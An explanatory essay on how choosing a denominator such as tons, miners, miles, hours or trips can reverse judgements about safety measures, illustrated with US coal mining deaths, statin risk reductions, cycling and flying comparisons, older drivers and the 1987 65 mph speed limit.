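# How the choice of denominator decides whether a safety measure looks worthwhile

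## Counts, exposure and rates

A safety rate is a count of harmful events, such as deaths, infections or crashes, divided by a denominator, such as miles, hours, patients or years. More than one denominator is usually reasonable, and a safety measure that looks worthwhile with one can look useless or even harmful with another. The problem is familiar in transport, medicine and industrial safety, and has come up again with driverless cars and chatbots.

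In *Risk/Benefit Analysis* (1982), Crouch and Wilson plotted accidental deaths in American coal mines from 1950 to 1970 and showed that deaths per million tons of coal fell while deaths per thousand miners rose. Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health* (1989), gives the change over those years as 1.15 to 0.42 per million tons and 1.33 to 1.81 per thousand miners.

Official counts also show both trends. The table below takes deaths and workforce from *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, published by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate. It takes tonnages from *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011*, published by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Each rate is deaths divided by either workforce or tonnage.

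| | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | −60% |
| Miners | 483,239 | 144,480 | −70% |
| Coal mined (million short tons) | 560.4 | 612.7 | +9% |
| Deaths per million tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | −63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | +35% |
| Tons per miner | 1,160 | 4,241 | +266% |

The bottom row shows why the other two rates moved in opposite directions. Deaths per ton equal deaths per miner divided by tons per miner. New machinery let each miner produce nearly 3.7 times as much coal, so deaths per ton fell even though each miner's risk rose by about a third. If that risk had stayed at its 1950 level, the per-ton rate would have fallen further, to 0.31, without any improvement in roof supports or ventilation.

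The rise in deaths per miner is less certain than the fall in deaths per ton. Laird calls the rise substantial, while the psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Risk Game*, calls the mines only "marginally riskier" for each employee. Slovic is closer. The rate per thousand miners was 1.78 in 1951, 2.31 in 1968 and 1.27 in 1971, so the change depends heavily on which two years one compares. The rate averaged 1.54 over the five years around 1950 and 1.55 over the five years around 1970. A miner's yearly risk therefore did not improve over two decades in which deaths per ton fell by nearly two thirds.

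Crouch and Wilson thought deaths per ton the better measure "from a national point of view", since the country needs a certain amount of coal, and deaths per employee perhaps more relevant to a labor leader. A mine owner or an energy minister would presumably cite deaths per ton, while a union, or someone deciding whether to work underground, would cite deaths per miner. Laird objects that Crouch and Wilson's description makes the per-ton figure sound like the public interest and the per-miner figure like the pleading of a special interest. Crouch and Wilson wanted the analyst to show the decision-maker both figures. Laird doubts that this is enough, since nothing in the method of risk assessment ensures that an analyst will think of every way to present the data. That seems right, since even Laird's own account omits the total number of deaths, which fell from 643 to 260. The table also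 leaves out the hundreds of thousands of people who left the mines and the risks they then faced in other jobs or out of work.

### The vocabulary of rates

To illustrate the main terms, suppose a town swimming pool receives 100,000 visits a year, visitors spend an average of half an hour in the water per visit, and lifeguards pull out 20 people a year.

The *numerator* here is the 20 rescues. Somebody had to decide to count rescues but not swimmers who cough up water and carry on. Slovic points out that even counting deaths involves a choice. A simple tally gives every death equal weight, whereas a count of lost life expectancy gives more weight to the deaths of young people.

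The denominator could be visits, individual visitors, hours in the water or the pool itself. The same choice arises with real statistics. MSHA counted 28 deaths across all American mining in fiscal year 2025, which is one death per 11,700 miners or one per 449 mines. MSHA's own fatal injury rate for that year, based on hours worked, is 0.0101.

The numerator and denominator also have to match. The Northwest Center for Public Health Practice teaches that in a proportion, the people in the numerator must come from the population at risk in the denominator. Mismatches are easy to make. Laird gives coal output as 516 million tons in 1950, which is the EIA figure without anthracite (hard coal). Dividing all 643 deaths by that tonnage would give 1.25 deaths per million tons instead of 1.15. Since 1973, MSHA has included office workers in its coal table, which presumably adds many people to the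 denominator and very few deaths to the numerator.

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for the harm to occur. At the pool, it is 50,000 swimmer-hours a year. A denominator is often a stand-in for exposure, and sometimes a poor one. For example, a count of visits includes parents who sit at the edge of the pool and never swim, although they add no exposure.

A *per-use rate* is the amount of harm per use, such as per trip, dose, query or visit to the pool. Twenty rescues over 100,000 visits is a rate of one rescue per 5,000 visits.

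A *per-time rate* is harm per hour, day or year of operation or exposure. For example, the pool has one rescue per 2,500 swimmer-hours. Epidemiologists call this an incidence rate. Columbia University's *Incidence Rate* defines its denominator as the sum of the time that each person spends at risk and under observation. Martin's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* explains that 100 people followed for two years therefore produce the same denominator as 200 people followed for one. The two groups are interchangeable only if the danger stays steady. If most of the harm comes in the second year, the 200 people will look much safer than the 100.

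Martin also notes that the units of such a denominator are arbitrary. MSHA reports about 0.2 coal-mining deaths per 200,000 hours in 1970, or about one per million hours. Changing the unit this way doesn't affect a comparison between two years, but replacing hours with tons can, because the number of tons mined per hour may change. After 1970, using hours or miners as the denominator gave similar results. Between 1970 and 1980, coal deaths per hour and per miner both fell by 71%, because the hours worked per miner hardly changed.

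*Per-deployment risk* is the chance that one released system causes a given harm over its whole period of use. For the pool, it might be the chance that at least one person drowns there between its opening and its final closure. Suppose the chance of drowning is one in ten million per visit and the pool gets four million visits over 40 years. If the visits are independent, the chance of at least one drowning is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^4,000,000, or about 33%, even though the risk on each visit is small enough for a swimmer to ignore.

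*Aggregate harm* is the total across everyone and every system in a period, with no other denominator. In a country with 1,000 such pools, the expected total is ten drownings a year. If the number of visits doubles, the expected total rises to twenty, even though each visit is no more dangerous than before.

### Relative and absolute reductions

The terms so far describe a level of harm, and another set describes how a safety measure changes that level. Suppose that over a given period, 2 in 1,000 people suffer a certain injury without the measure and 1 in 1,000 do with it.

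The *relative risk reduction* is the share of the original risk that the measure removes, here (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or 50%. The *absolute risk reduction* is the original risk minus the remaining risk, here 0.2% − 0.1% = 0.1 percentage points, or one fewer injury per 1,000 people. The *number needed to treat* is how many people must receive the measure to prevent one event. *Terms used in therapeutics* defines it as one divided by the absolute risk reduction, rounded up to a whole number, which here gives 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000 people.

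All three figures are correct, though "halves the risk" and "helps one person in a thousand" leave very different impressions. Only the relative figure gives no information about the size of the original risk. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, illustrate this with statins, which cut the risk of heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about 20% in patients with very different starting risks. For someone with a 1% chance of such an event over ten years, a 20% cut removes 0.2 percentage points, and doctors would have to treat 500 such patients to prevent one event. For someone with a 20% chance, it removes 4 points, and the number needed to treat is 25.

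The number needed to treat can mislead because it sounds concrete. Root and Smeeth stress that it applies to a particular population and length of treatment, and that it depends on a comparison with the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened over the same period without the measure. A trial estimates this from its control group. The time frame is easy to lose, and Root and Smeeth themselves first give the 500 and the 25 for ten years of treatment but a few paragraphs later write "per year", which would make statins about ten times as effective. Suissa (2015), in *The Number Needed to Treat*, found more technical errors in published research. In one trial, 3,845 very elderly patients with high blood pressure received either a diuretic or a placebo, and the reported number needed to treat was 94 over two years to prevent one stroke. The number is 63 when the calculation allows for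 the different lengths of time patients spent in the trial.

The number needed to treat also approaches infinity as the absolute reduction approaches zero. Root and Smeeth cite a trial of physiotherapy for sprained ankles in which 6% more patients reported a good recovery, with a plausible range from 3% fewer to 15% more. Expressed as numbers needed to treat, that range runs from one extra poor recovery for every 33 patients, through infinity, to one extra good recovery for every 7. The percentages are easier to follow, so the absolute reduction is the safer figure to quote for uncertain or very small effects.

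This arithmetic doesn't determine which denominator to use. American coal mining had a relative risk reduction of 63% per ton of coal between 1950 and 1970, but the same formula gives a 35% increase in risk per miner.

### Four meanings of "worthwhile"

People may agree on every number and still disagree about whether a safety measure is worthwhile, because they mean different things by "worthwhile". The word can have at least four meanings here, and each tends to need its own denominator.

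When a safety measure is meant to lower the risk for the person who uses the product or does the job, the natural denominator is the one that fits the decision that person faces. Someone deciding whether to swim this afternoon needs the risk per visit. Someone considering a career in mining needs the risk per year, rather than per ton of coal, and the number of years they would work. At the 1970 rate, 30 years underground would have carried about a 5% chance of dying in an accident.

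A second meaning is that the measure reduces total harm. The right figure is then total harm over a fixed period, compared with what would have happened without the measure and not divided by users or uses. Health ministers and insurers often think this way. By this standard, the coal industry did clearly better in 1970 than in 1950, with 383 fewer deaths in the year, even though the remaining miners were no safer. But the workforce had shrunk by 70%, so the drop in deaths does not show how much any safety measure helped.

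Third, a measure may be worthwhile in the sense that it avoids enough harm for what it costs. The denominator is now money, as in deaths avoided per million pounds. In another English coal-mining case, Edwards v. National Coal Board, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. It held that one must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats this as the key case. For its own cost-benefit analyses, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) used a benchmark of about £1 million for preventing one death, but cautioned that this is not what society or a court might consider a real person's life to be worth.

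Under that benchmark, the value of a measure depends on the absolute reduction in risk. A measure that cuts the risk of death from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 is worth up to £1,000 per person protected, while one that cuts it from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000 is worth up to £10, even though both halve the risk.

However, HSE does not base every decision on the calculation alone. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licensing for commercial providers of certain adventure activities, although the official consultation paper acknowledged that the historic risk of death was low. The decision was driven by public concern and would not have followed from any choice of denominator.

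The fourth meaning is that the measure brings a risk under a required threshold. Whoever wrote the rule has already chosen the unit. For sites that handle dangerous substances, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* sorts risks into three bands: intolerable, tolerable if "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and broadly acceptable. The bands for individuals use the chance of death per year, and HSE has a separate diagram for societal risk. HSE's limits for airborne chemicals at work are concentrations averaged over a period, such as eight hours or fifteen minutes, so a short burst of fumes can exceed the fifteen-minute limit while staying within the eight-hour one.

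The choice of unit matters most for industries whose death rates are close to the safety limit. American coal mines would have exceeded a hypothetical annual limit of one death per million tons of coal in 1950 but met it in 1970. They would have exceeded an annual limit of one death per thousand miners in both years.

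## When changing the unit can reverse the verdict

Often the unit makes no difference to the verdict. Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot for $0.001 per conversation, and the filter prevents one harm worth $50,000 in every 10 million conversations. Over those 10 million conversations, the filter costs $10,000 and returns five times that. For a single conversation, the cost is $0.001 and the benefit is $0.005. For a user with 200 conversations a year, they are $0.20 and $1.00, and for a company with a billion conversations a year, $1 million and $5 million. The ratio is always five because changing the unit multiplies or divides the cost and the benefit by the same number.

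Half a cent and $5 million support the same decision, though they may make different impressions. The ratio of benefit to cost changes only if somebody uses a different exposure for each. For example, if the filter blocks 1% of conversations, its benefit is $0.50 per blocked conversation. Dividing that by a cost of $0.001 for every conversation, blocked or not, would make the filter appear to return 500 times its cost.

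Deaths per mile equal deaths per hour divided by speed, so if a safety measure leaves speed unchanged, both rates fall by the same percentage. If the measure changes speed, the percentages differ, and one rate can rise while the other falls, as happened in the coal mines when output per miner grew.

Changing the denominator can reverse the verdict when a safety measure changes how much people use something or which uses remain, or when the alternatives differ in speed, size or the number of people they carry. Even when the rates all favour the same option, a decision-maker can reach opposite verdicts by applying the same numerical cut-off for negligible risk to different units.

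### Measures that change exposure

Total harm H is the rate of harm r multiplied by exposure E, or H = rE. Suppose a measure cuts the rate by a share a but also makes exposure grow by a share b. The new total is (1 − a)r × (1 + b)E, which is lower than the old one only if

(1 − a)(1 + b) < 1, or equivalently b < a/(1 − a).

For a measure that halves the rate per use, a/(1 − a) is 0.5/0.5, or 100%, so total harm falls as long as exposure less than doubles. If there were 1,000 injuries a year before, the same measure leaves 800 if exposure grows by 60% and 1,250 if it grows by 150%.

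The growth in use needed to cancel a cut in the rate rises steeply with the size of the cut. Growth of 11% cancels a 10% cut, and 25% cancels a 20% cut, but it takes 900% to cancel a 90% cut. Extra use is therefore a much more serious objection to a weak measure than to a strong one.

Exposure can also grow in more than one way. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in an American report on tobacco, uses a formula from the drug policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter, in which total harm is harmfulness per use, times intensity per user, times prevalence of use. Suppose a new version of a product is 30% less harmful per use, but existing users use it 25% more often and the number of users grows by 20%. Harm per user falls by 12.5% (0.7 × 1.25 = 0.875), but total harm rises by 5% (0.875 × 1.2 = 1.05). The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 30% reduction in harm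 per use even though total harm had increased.

Lower perceived danger could make more people start using a product, fewer quit and more former users relapse. The size of this response has to be measured, and the National Academies chapter gives examples in which it was small. Peltzman concluded in 1975 that changes in drivers' behavior had more than offset improvements in car safety, but later research refuted this. People in safer cars speed more, but deaths and injuries still fall overall. For example, Chirinko and Harper found in 1993 that air bags cut deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, although deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car rose. Speeding changes the risk per mile rather than the number of miles driven, so *a* should be the cut in the rate that remains after drivers have responded.

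Critics of handing out condoms in schools feared that many more students would have sex, which would mean a large *b*. Four studies found little evidence of any increase. But in Seattle, the programs didn't increase condom use either, so the value of *a* may also have been close to zero.

The formula also assumes that doubling exposure doubles the harm, which is often false on roads. Hauer (1995), in *On Exposure and Accident Rate*, points out that the relationship between traffic and accidents is rarely a straight line, so the same road has different accident rates at different traffic volumes. Elvik, in *Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist*, describes data in which accidents less than double when traffic doubles ("safety in numbers") and data in which they more than double.

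The break-even point depends on how accidents increase with traffic. If accidents are proportional to traffic raised to the power k, a measure that halves accidents at any given volume of traffic lowers the total as long as traffic grows by less than 2^(1/k) − 1. That limit is 138% if k is 0.8 and 78% if k is 1.2. With k at 0.8, a doubling of traffic would also lower the accident rate by 13% without any safety measure, and an official who looked only at the rate might credit the fall to a measure introduced that year.

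### Growth that would have come anyway

Exposure often grows for reasons unrelated to safety. The National Academies' *Key Transportation Indicators* (2002) describes a US dispute over whether truck safety was getting worse, because deaths in truck crashes were rising, or better, because deaths per truck mile were falling. Both trends were real because truck travel had grown faster than the risk per mile had fallen. Safer trucks presumably had little to do with the growth in freight, so the rise in deaths is weak evidence against whatever made each mile safer.

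Only growth in exposure that the measure causes should count against it, so b in the formula is the difference between exposure with and without the measure over the same period, not the difference between exposure before and after it.

Suppose a product causes 1,000 injuries in 10 million uses a year. The manufacturer adds a safety feature that halves the injury rate, and five years later there are 1,250 injuries in 25 million uses a year. If use would otherwise have stayed at 10 million, the feature has added 250 injuries a year. If use would have reached 20 million anyway, there would have been 2,000 injuries without the feature, so it prevents 750 a year. In that case the feature increased use by 25%, far less than the 100% increase that would cancel out the lower injury rate. The observed figures are the same in both cases, so no choice of denominator can settle which is right. That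 requires evidence of how much use would have grown without the feature, such as a comparison with similar places that did not get it.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a US government agency, warns that raw death counts can mislead when the amount of travel changes, and recommends rates instead. That advice is good when the growth has outside causes, but following it can hide harm when the safety measure caused the growth. Epidemiologists call the general mistake overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* (2026) explains that it means adjusting for a mediator, which is something through which a treatment produces part of its effect. This adjustment removes that part from the estimate. Extra use caused by a safety measure is a mediator, so dividing by uses removes its contribution to the harm.

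One remedy is to use a denominator that the measure cannot change. If the manufacturer gave the feature to a randomly chosen half of its customers, it could compare injuries per customer between the two halves. That comparison would account for both the greater safety of each use and any increase in use, but it would leave out any new customers the feature attracts.

A denominator can also hide a safety measure's benefit by falling along with the accidents. Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen (2015) argue that, in theory, the best measure of exposure is the number of events that could lead to an accident, but that using it risks "controlling away" factors that create accidents. Suppose a new junction layout halves the number of times that cars cross each other's paths, and accidents halve as a result. The number of accidents per crossing stays the same, so the layout looks useless when judged by that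 rate.

Even when a measure does increase use of a product, the added use may replace something more harmful. If the use that led to the additional 250 injuries had replaced use of another product that would have caused 400, the feature would still have reduced harm overall. The comparison therefore has to include what people would have done without the feature.

### Measures that change the mix

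In *Motor Vehicle Occupant Fatality Risk Based on Person-Time Exposed*, a report for the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, Morris (2015) explains that the overall rate is the average of the rates for each part of the exposure, weighted by that part's share of the total. If a measure removes mainly low-risk exposure, the average rate for the remaining exposure goes up.

Suppose a machine has 900,000 routine uses a year, with one injury per 100,000, and 100,000 difficult uses, with one injury per 1,000. Routine use causes 9 injuries and difficult use causes 100, for an overall rate of 10.9 per 100,000 uses. A safety campaign then persuades people to give up 600,000 unnecessary routine uses.

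| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routine uses | 900,000 | 300,000 |
| Difficult uses | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Injuries | 109 | 103 |
| Injuries per 100,000 uses | 10.9 | 25.8 |

The campaign prevented six injuries and did not make any individual use more dangerous, yet the number of injuries per use more than doubled. Hospitals can run into this problem when they stop using catheters in patients who hardly need them.

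The same arithmetic can make an operator look safer even if it does nothing about safety. Adding a million routine uses to the original million would cause ten more injuries but cut the injury rate from 10.9 to about 6 per 100,000 uses.

Reporting routine and difficult uses separately solves the problem in this example because neither rate changes. Morris's data show how widely risk can vary around an average. In 2009, American men and boys in cars and other light vehicles died at a rate of 0.35 per million hours of travel on Saturdays overall, but at 6.49 between midnight and 3 a.m., about 19 times the Saturday average. For males aged 15 to 19, the rate between 3 and 6 a.m. on Sunday was 20, about 36 times their Sunday average. Moving daytime car trips onto trains could therefore prevent deaths while raising the average risk per hour in a car.

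Rates become unreliable when the data are divided too finely. One of Morris's highest rates, 58 deaths per million hours of travel for a group of people aged 70 or over, is based on about four deaths in 70,000 hours, and Morris labels it unstable.

### Small risks and fixed thresholds

The calculation for the swimming pool's 40 years works for any repeated risk. If a harm has probability p on each of n independent uses, the chance of suffering it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to n × p when n × p is small.

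If a device has a one-in-a-million chance of killing its user each time, someone who uses it 1,000 times a year for 50 years has a 4.9% chance of dying from it. A guard that halves the risk would lower that to 2.5%, saving about one life for every 41 lifelong users. Per use, the guard removes a risk of one in two million. A person who ignores all risks below one in 100,000 would dismiss the guard when thinking about the next use, just as a driver may leave a seat belt off for one short trip. The same person would want the guard when thinking about the next 50 years.

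The verdict reverses because the unit changed while the threshold stayed the same. Over 50,000 uses, a one in 100,000 risk of death per use becomes a 39% chance of death. Few people who set the per-use limit would accept a limit of 39%, although the two are equivalent over that many uses.

Applying a risk threshold to individuals can also hide a large total harm. The National Academies chapter cites research finding that light drinkers account for almost half the damage associated with alcohol. Each has only a small to moderate chance of an accident or injury, but there are many of them. A program that treated only high-risk drinkers would miss that damage.

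But a longer period doesn't always make a safety measure look better. Across ten million uses of the device, the expected number of deaths is ten without the guard and five with it. The chance of at least one death is 99.995% without the guard and 99.3% with it. The guard looks nearly useless by that measure, even though it would be expected to save five lives. The chance of at least one event is informative when a single event would be a disaster, but expected totals are more useful when events are likely to recur.

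The accumulation formula also assumes that the risks from each exposure are independent. If one person in a million has a fatal allergy to a drug and everybody else can take it safely, a randomly chosen person has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from it, whether they take one dose or 50,000.

### Differences in speed, size and occupancy

Different denominators can give the most sharply conflicting results when people compare different vehicles. Suppose a car carries two people at 30 miles an hour, with 0.3 deaths per million person-hours, and a train carries 200 people at 120 miles an hour, with 0.6. The train is twice as dangerous per person-hour but half as dangerous per person-mile, because it covers four times the distance in an hour. Per vehicle-mile, it is 50 times as dangerous, because it carries 100 times as many people.

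Mixing these units is an easy mistake. In *Is it safer to fly or drive?*, Evans, Frick and Schwing objected that the most widely quoted comparison of flying and driving used passenger-miles for airlines and vehicle-miles for roads.

Morris compared eight common measures of travel risk and showed that seven of them equal the eighth, deaths per hour of a person's travel, multiplied by another factor. Morris calls these hours of travel person-time.

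| Deaths divided by | Deaths per person-hour multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Person-time | 1 |
| Person-distance | 1 ÷ speed |
| Vehicle-time | People per vehicle |
| Vehicle-distance | People per vehicle ÷ speed |
| Population | Person-hours of travel per resident |
| Registered vehicles | Person-hours per registered vehicle |
| Licensed drivers | Person-hours per licensed driver |
| Trips | Person-hours per trip |

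Morris concludes that the other measures confuse risk with speed, occupancy or the amount of travel, and recommends person-time for all comparisons of fatality risk. In one of Morris's examples, a government website divided deaths by the whole US population and reported that the risk from motor vehicles was 13 times the risk from motorcycles. Americans spend far more time in cars than on motorcycles, and Morris says that a comparison per hour would give the opposite result. The website's figure is therefore a poor guide to whether to buy a motorcycle, but it is a sensible measure of which vehicles kill more Americans.

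The choice of denominator made little difference to some of Morris's results. Fatality risk rose steeply from age 10 to the early twenties, leveled off in middle age and rose again in old age, whether the denominator was population or hours in a vehicle. Males had the higher risk by both measures. Presumably these groups differ less in how many hours they travel than in how dangerous each hour is.

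The algebra in the table gives no reason to prefer time either, since one could just as well start with deaths per person-mile and multiply by speed to get deaths per person-hour. Morris's case for time therefore rests mainly on examples meant to show that using distance leads to absurdity. In the central example, people travel by car at 100 miles an hour instead of 50. Unless the faster speed at least doubles their risk per hour, their risk per mile goes down, which Morris considers absurd because driving at 100 is obviously more dangerous.

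A higher speed can raise the risk per hour and still lower the risk of a trip. A 100-mile trip takes two hours at 50 miles an hour and one hour at 100. If the risk per hour is 50% higher at the higher speed, the risk of the whole trip is 25% lower. In *Planes vs. Cars*, the physicist Carroll (2005) objects to comparing risk per hour because, apart from the occasional pleasure trip, people travel to reach a particular place, not to spend a certain number of hours traveling. Carroll reports that an hour in a car and an hour in a plane carry about the same risk of death, but concludes that flying is safer because the same journey takes fewer hours.

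For real cars, the two measures in Morris's example may not conflict. Morris says that crash rates and severity both increase exponentially with speed. If the risk per hour more than doubles between 50 and 100 miles an hour, the risk per mile rises too, and driving faster is riskier by both measures.

Carroll's objection seems right for most journeys. It is weaker when people choose the time and let the distance vary, as with a delivery driver on an eight-hour shift or someone who cycles for an hour's exercise. It can also fail when faster travel changes where people go. If a new road doubles driving speeds and commuters move twice as far from work, they spend as long in the car as before. Their daily risk then depends on the risk per hour, so a lower risk per mile doesn't by itself make them safer.

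Another advantage of time is that it allows comparisons with activities that cover no distance, such as staying at home, which has a death rate per hour but not per mile. The article *Travel Safety*, which also prefers deaths per passenger-hour, considers the choice between traveling and not traveling at all.

Guler, Grembek and Ragland, in *Using Time-Based Metrics to Compare Crash Risk Across Modes and Locations*, make a more modest case for time. They treat it as the basic measure from which one can easily derive others, such as risk per mile. A traveler could multiply the risk per hour by the hours each route takes and compare the results. This answers Carroll's objection as long as the danger is spread fairly evenly over the journey. Evans, replying to a reader in *American Scientist*, thinks that is roughly true on the ground, where risk is about proportional to distance or time, but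 not in the air, where most crashes happen soon after takeoff or just before landing.

In *Measure for Measure*, the statistician Barnett (2007) reaches the same conclusion about flying and recommends measuring risk per flight. Barnett estimates that flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is about three times as risky as flying nonstop, even though the miles and the hours in the air are almost the same.

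## Transport records measured per mile, hour, trip and person

### Cycling, driving and flying

In Denmark in 1992, cyclists were four to five times as likely as drivers to die per kilometer traveled, but about equally likely to die per trip or per hour. Walking was more than ten times as risky as driving per kilometer, but not markedly different per trip or per hour. Thomas Krag, a former head of the Danish Cyclists' Federation, presents these comparisons in *Cycling, Safety & Health* (2011). He took the data from *Safer without the car* (1996), which used Statistics Denmark's figures for people aged 16 to 74.

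These results are consistent only if the average car trip covered roughly four or five times the distance of the average cycle trip, at roughly four or five times the speed. For a fixed errand, the relevant comparison is per kilometer, for the reason Carroll gave about planes and cars. Krag accepts that a car owner who starts cycling on short trips may face a higher risk of injury.

Deciding whether to own a car is different, because people without cars travel less far. Using Danish data from 1997, Krag multiplied the risk of death per kilometer for each means of transport by the distance people traveled that way, then added up the results. The total was lowest in households without a car, whose members made almost as many trips as everyone else. Krag probably overestimated the danger of owning a car by giving every kilometer of driving the same risk, since long drives are mostly on the safest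 roads.

Comparisons often omit the unit. The International Transport Forum cites a Dutch estimate that cyclists are 5.5 times as likely to die as car occupants "per unit of exposure". That is close to Krag's ratio per kilometer, and a reader who assumed the unit was hours could be badly misled.

Beck, Dellinger and O'Neil (2007), in *Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Rates by Mode of Travel, United States*, divided deaths and injuries from 1999 to 2003 by the number of trips people reported in a national survey. They chose trips because they doubted that people report distances accurately. They also quoted deaths per head of population for 2004.

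| | Deaths per 100,000 people | Deaths per 100 million trips | Nonfatal injuries per 100 million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 12.7 | 9.2 | 803 |
| Pedestrians | 1.6 | 13.7 | 216 |
| Cyclists | 0.3 | 21.0 | 1,461 |

Vehicle occupants have the highest death rate per head and the lowest per trip, because Americans made 86% of their trips in passenger vehicles and only 0.8% by bicycle. The comparison also depends on whether deaths or injuries are counted. Pedestrians were 1.5 times as likely as people in passenger vehicles to die on a given trip, but only about a quarter as likely to suffer a nonfatal injury. The data include only crashes that involve a motor vehicle, so they exclude cyclists who fall on an empty road.

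American cyclists were 2.3 times as likely to die per trip as people in cars, whereas Krag found little difference in Denmark, so the Danish result does not hold for cycling everywhere.

Comparing flying with driving gives an even larger reversal. *An Interactive Tool to Compare and Communicate Traffic Safety Risks* (Fischbeck, Gengler and colleagues, 2007) reports that commercial flying looks 50 times as dangerous as driving in deaths per vehicle, but about a tenth as dangerous per mile or per trip. The per-vehicle figure is high mostly because each airliner carries many people and flies far.

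Fischbeck and colleagues find a milder version of the same problem in a newspaper report that called SUVs more dangerous than cars because they had 10% more deaths per registered vehicle. But SUVs also carried more people and covered more miles. In other comparisons, the unit affects only the size of the gap. American men's risk of death in passenger vehicles was 78% higher than women's per mile traveled, 94% higher per minute and 122% higher per trip.

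### Older drivers

Per-mile death rates have long made older drivers look dangerous, and many countries require them to renew their licenses regularly. In *Risk-Exposure Density and Mileage Bias in Crash Risk for Older Drivers*, Rolison and Moutari (2017) used several denominators to calculate American drivers' risk of dying in one- and two-car crashes between 2002 and 2012. The table shows the risk for drivers aged 70 and over as a multiple of the risk for those aged 60 to 69.

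| Deaths divided by | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 1.73 | 2.08 |
| Minutes | 1.44 | 1.64 |
| Trips | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| Active drivers | about 1.3 | about 1.5 |
| "Risk-exposure density" | 1.09 | 1.22 |

The row for active drivers comes from multiplying the rates above it by how much each group drives. The last row uses a denominator devised by Rolison and Moutari, which is minutes per mile multiplied by the number of trips. Older people make shorter and slower trips, which suggests that they do more of their driving on city streets. Dividing by miles ignores the greater number of junctions and other hazards in each mile there.

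But the new measure may overcorrect. It counts a 50-mile trip as no more exposure than a five-mile trip at the same speed. It also adds exposure for anyone who drives slowly because of poor eyesight, which makes that person's risk look lower. The figures per trip and per driver are easier to interpret.

A license lets someone drive for years, so the yearly risk per driver is more relevant to licensing than the risk per mile. By the yearly measure, men over 70 have about 1.3 times the risk of men in their sixties, while men aged 16 to 20 have about 2.6 times. Some of the increase in old age probably reflects frailty, since the same crash is more likely to kill an older person, and frailty is a weak reason to take away a license. But the study counts only drivers' own deaths, and a licensing authority would also want to know how many other people those drivers kill.

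These results weaken the case for limits based on age alone, but they don't show that tests of eyesight or cognition are useless. Rolison and Moutari cite earlier research in which older drivers with medium or high mileage crashed no more often per mile than younger ones. Low-mileage drivers had high crash rates at every age. A rule that kept older people off highways could increase their risk of crashing by moving their driving to more hazardous streets.

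People who lose their licenses still need to travel. In the data from Beck and colleagues, Americans aged 65 and over had 15 deaths per 100 million trips in passenger vehicles, 30 on foot and 2.4 by bus. Taking away an older person's license could therefore make them safer in a town with good buses and less safe in one without, although walking trips are presumably shorter than the drives they would replace.

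### The 65 mph speed limit

In 1987, Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles an hour. According to *Effect of Speed Limits on Speed Distributions and Highway Safety*, 38 states did so immediately and two more followed in 1988. A 1984 study had credited the lower limit with saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year.

Most researchers who studied the affected highways found more deaths. Garber and Graham (1990) modeled monthly deaths in each state and estimated an overall increase of about 15%, though deaths fell in some states. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone found that the new limit raised speeds by only about 2.5 miles an hour but fatality rates by roughly 35%.

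Lave and Elias (1994), in *Did the 65 mph Speed Limit Save Lives?*, argued that these studies should have looked at whole states. Under the old limit, states could lose federal highway money if too many drivers exceeded 55, so police concentrated on the interstates. Rural interstates took up 29% of patrol hours but had 9% of road deaths. A higher limit would let police spend more time on other work, such as catching drunk drivers, and would attract drivers from more dangerous side roads.

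To test this, Lave and Elias first compared the states that raised the limit with those that kept it at 55. Between 1986 and 1988, deaths per vehicle mile across all roads fell by 6.15% in the first group and 2.62% in the second, from which they calculated that the new limit had reduced the rate by 3.62%. They then ran regressions on monthly data from 1976 to 1990 for the 40 states that had changed their limits, allowing for unemployment, seat belt laws and long-term trends. The separate state estimates averaged a 3.4% fall in the death rate, and a model that combined the states gave a fall of 5.1%.

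Lave and Elias looked for a similar drop after 1987 in the states that had kept the old limit and found no consistent one, which makes a nationwide change a less likely explanation. However, those states were Alaska, Hawaii and eight states in the Northeast and mid-Atlantic, which may not be a good guide to what would have happened in Texas or Montana.

Lave and Elias's result also depends on the denominator. When they reran Garber and Graham's model using the number of deaths in the whole state, they found no detectable effect. They found a reduction only after dividing deaths by vehicle miles. Their evidence therefore supports a fall in the average risk per mile more strongly than it supports the claim that the new limit saved lives.

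If the higher limit encouraged people to drive more, the extra trips on relatively safe interstates would lower the statewide death rate while adding some deaths. In the states that raised the limit, traffic on rural interstates grew 1.73 times as fast as traffic overall. Lave and Elias took this as evidence that drivers had switched roads, but new trips could produce the same pattern.

They also had some evidence that police changed their priorities. Nevada reported moving resources to other enforcement, and four other states implied that they had too. *Resource Allocation in Public Policy* (Lave and Elias, 1997) repeated the argument. In reply, *A Reexamination of Resource Allocation Responses to the 65-MPH Speed Limit* (Greenstone, 2002) found no empirical evidence that drivers or police had shifted in the way Lave and Elias described. If Greenstone is right, the deaths on rural interstates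 are a good guide to the limit's overall effect.

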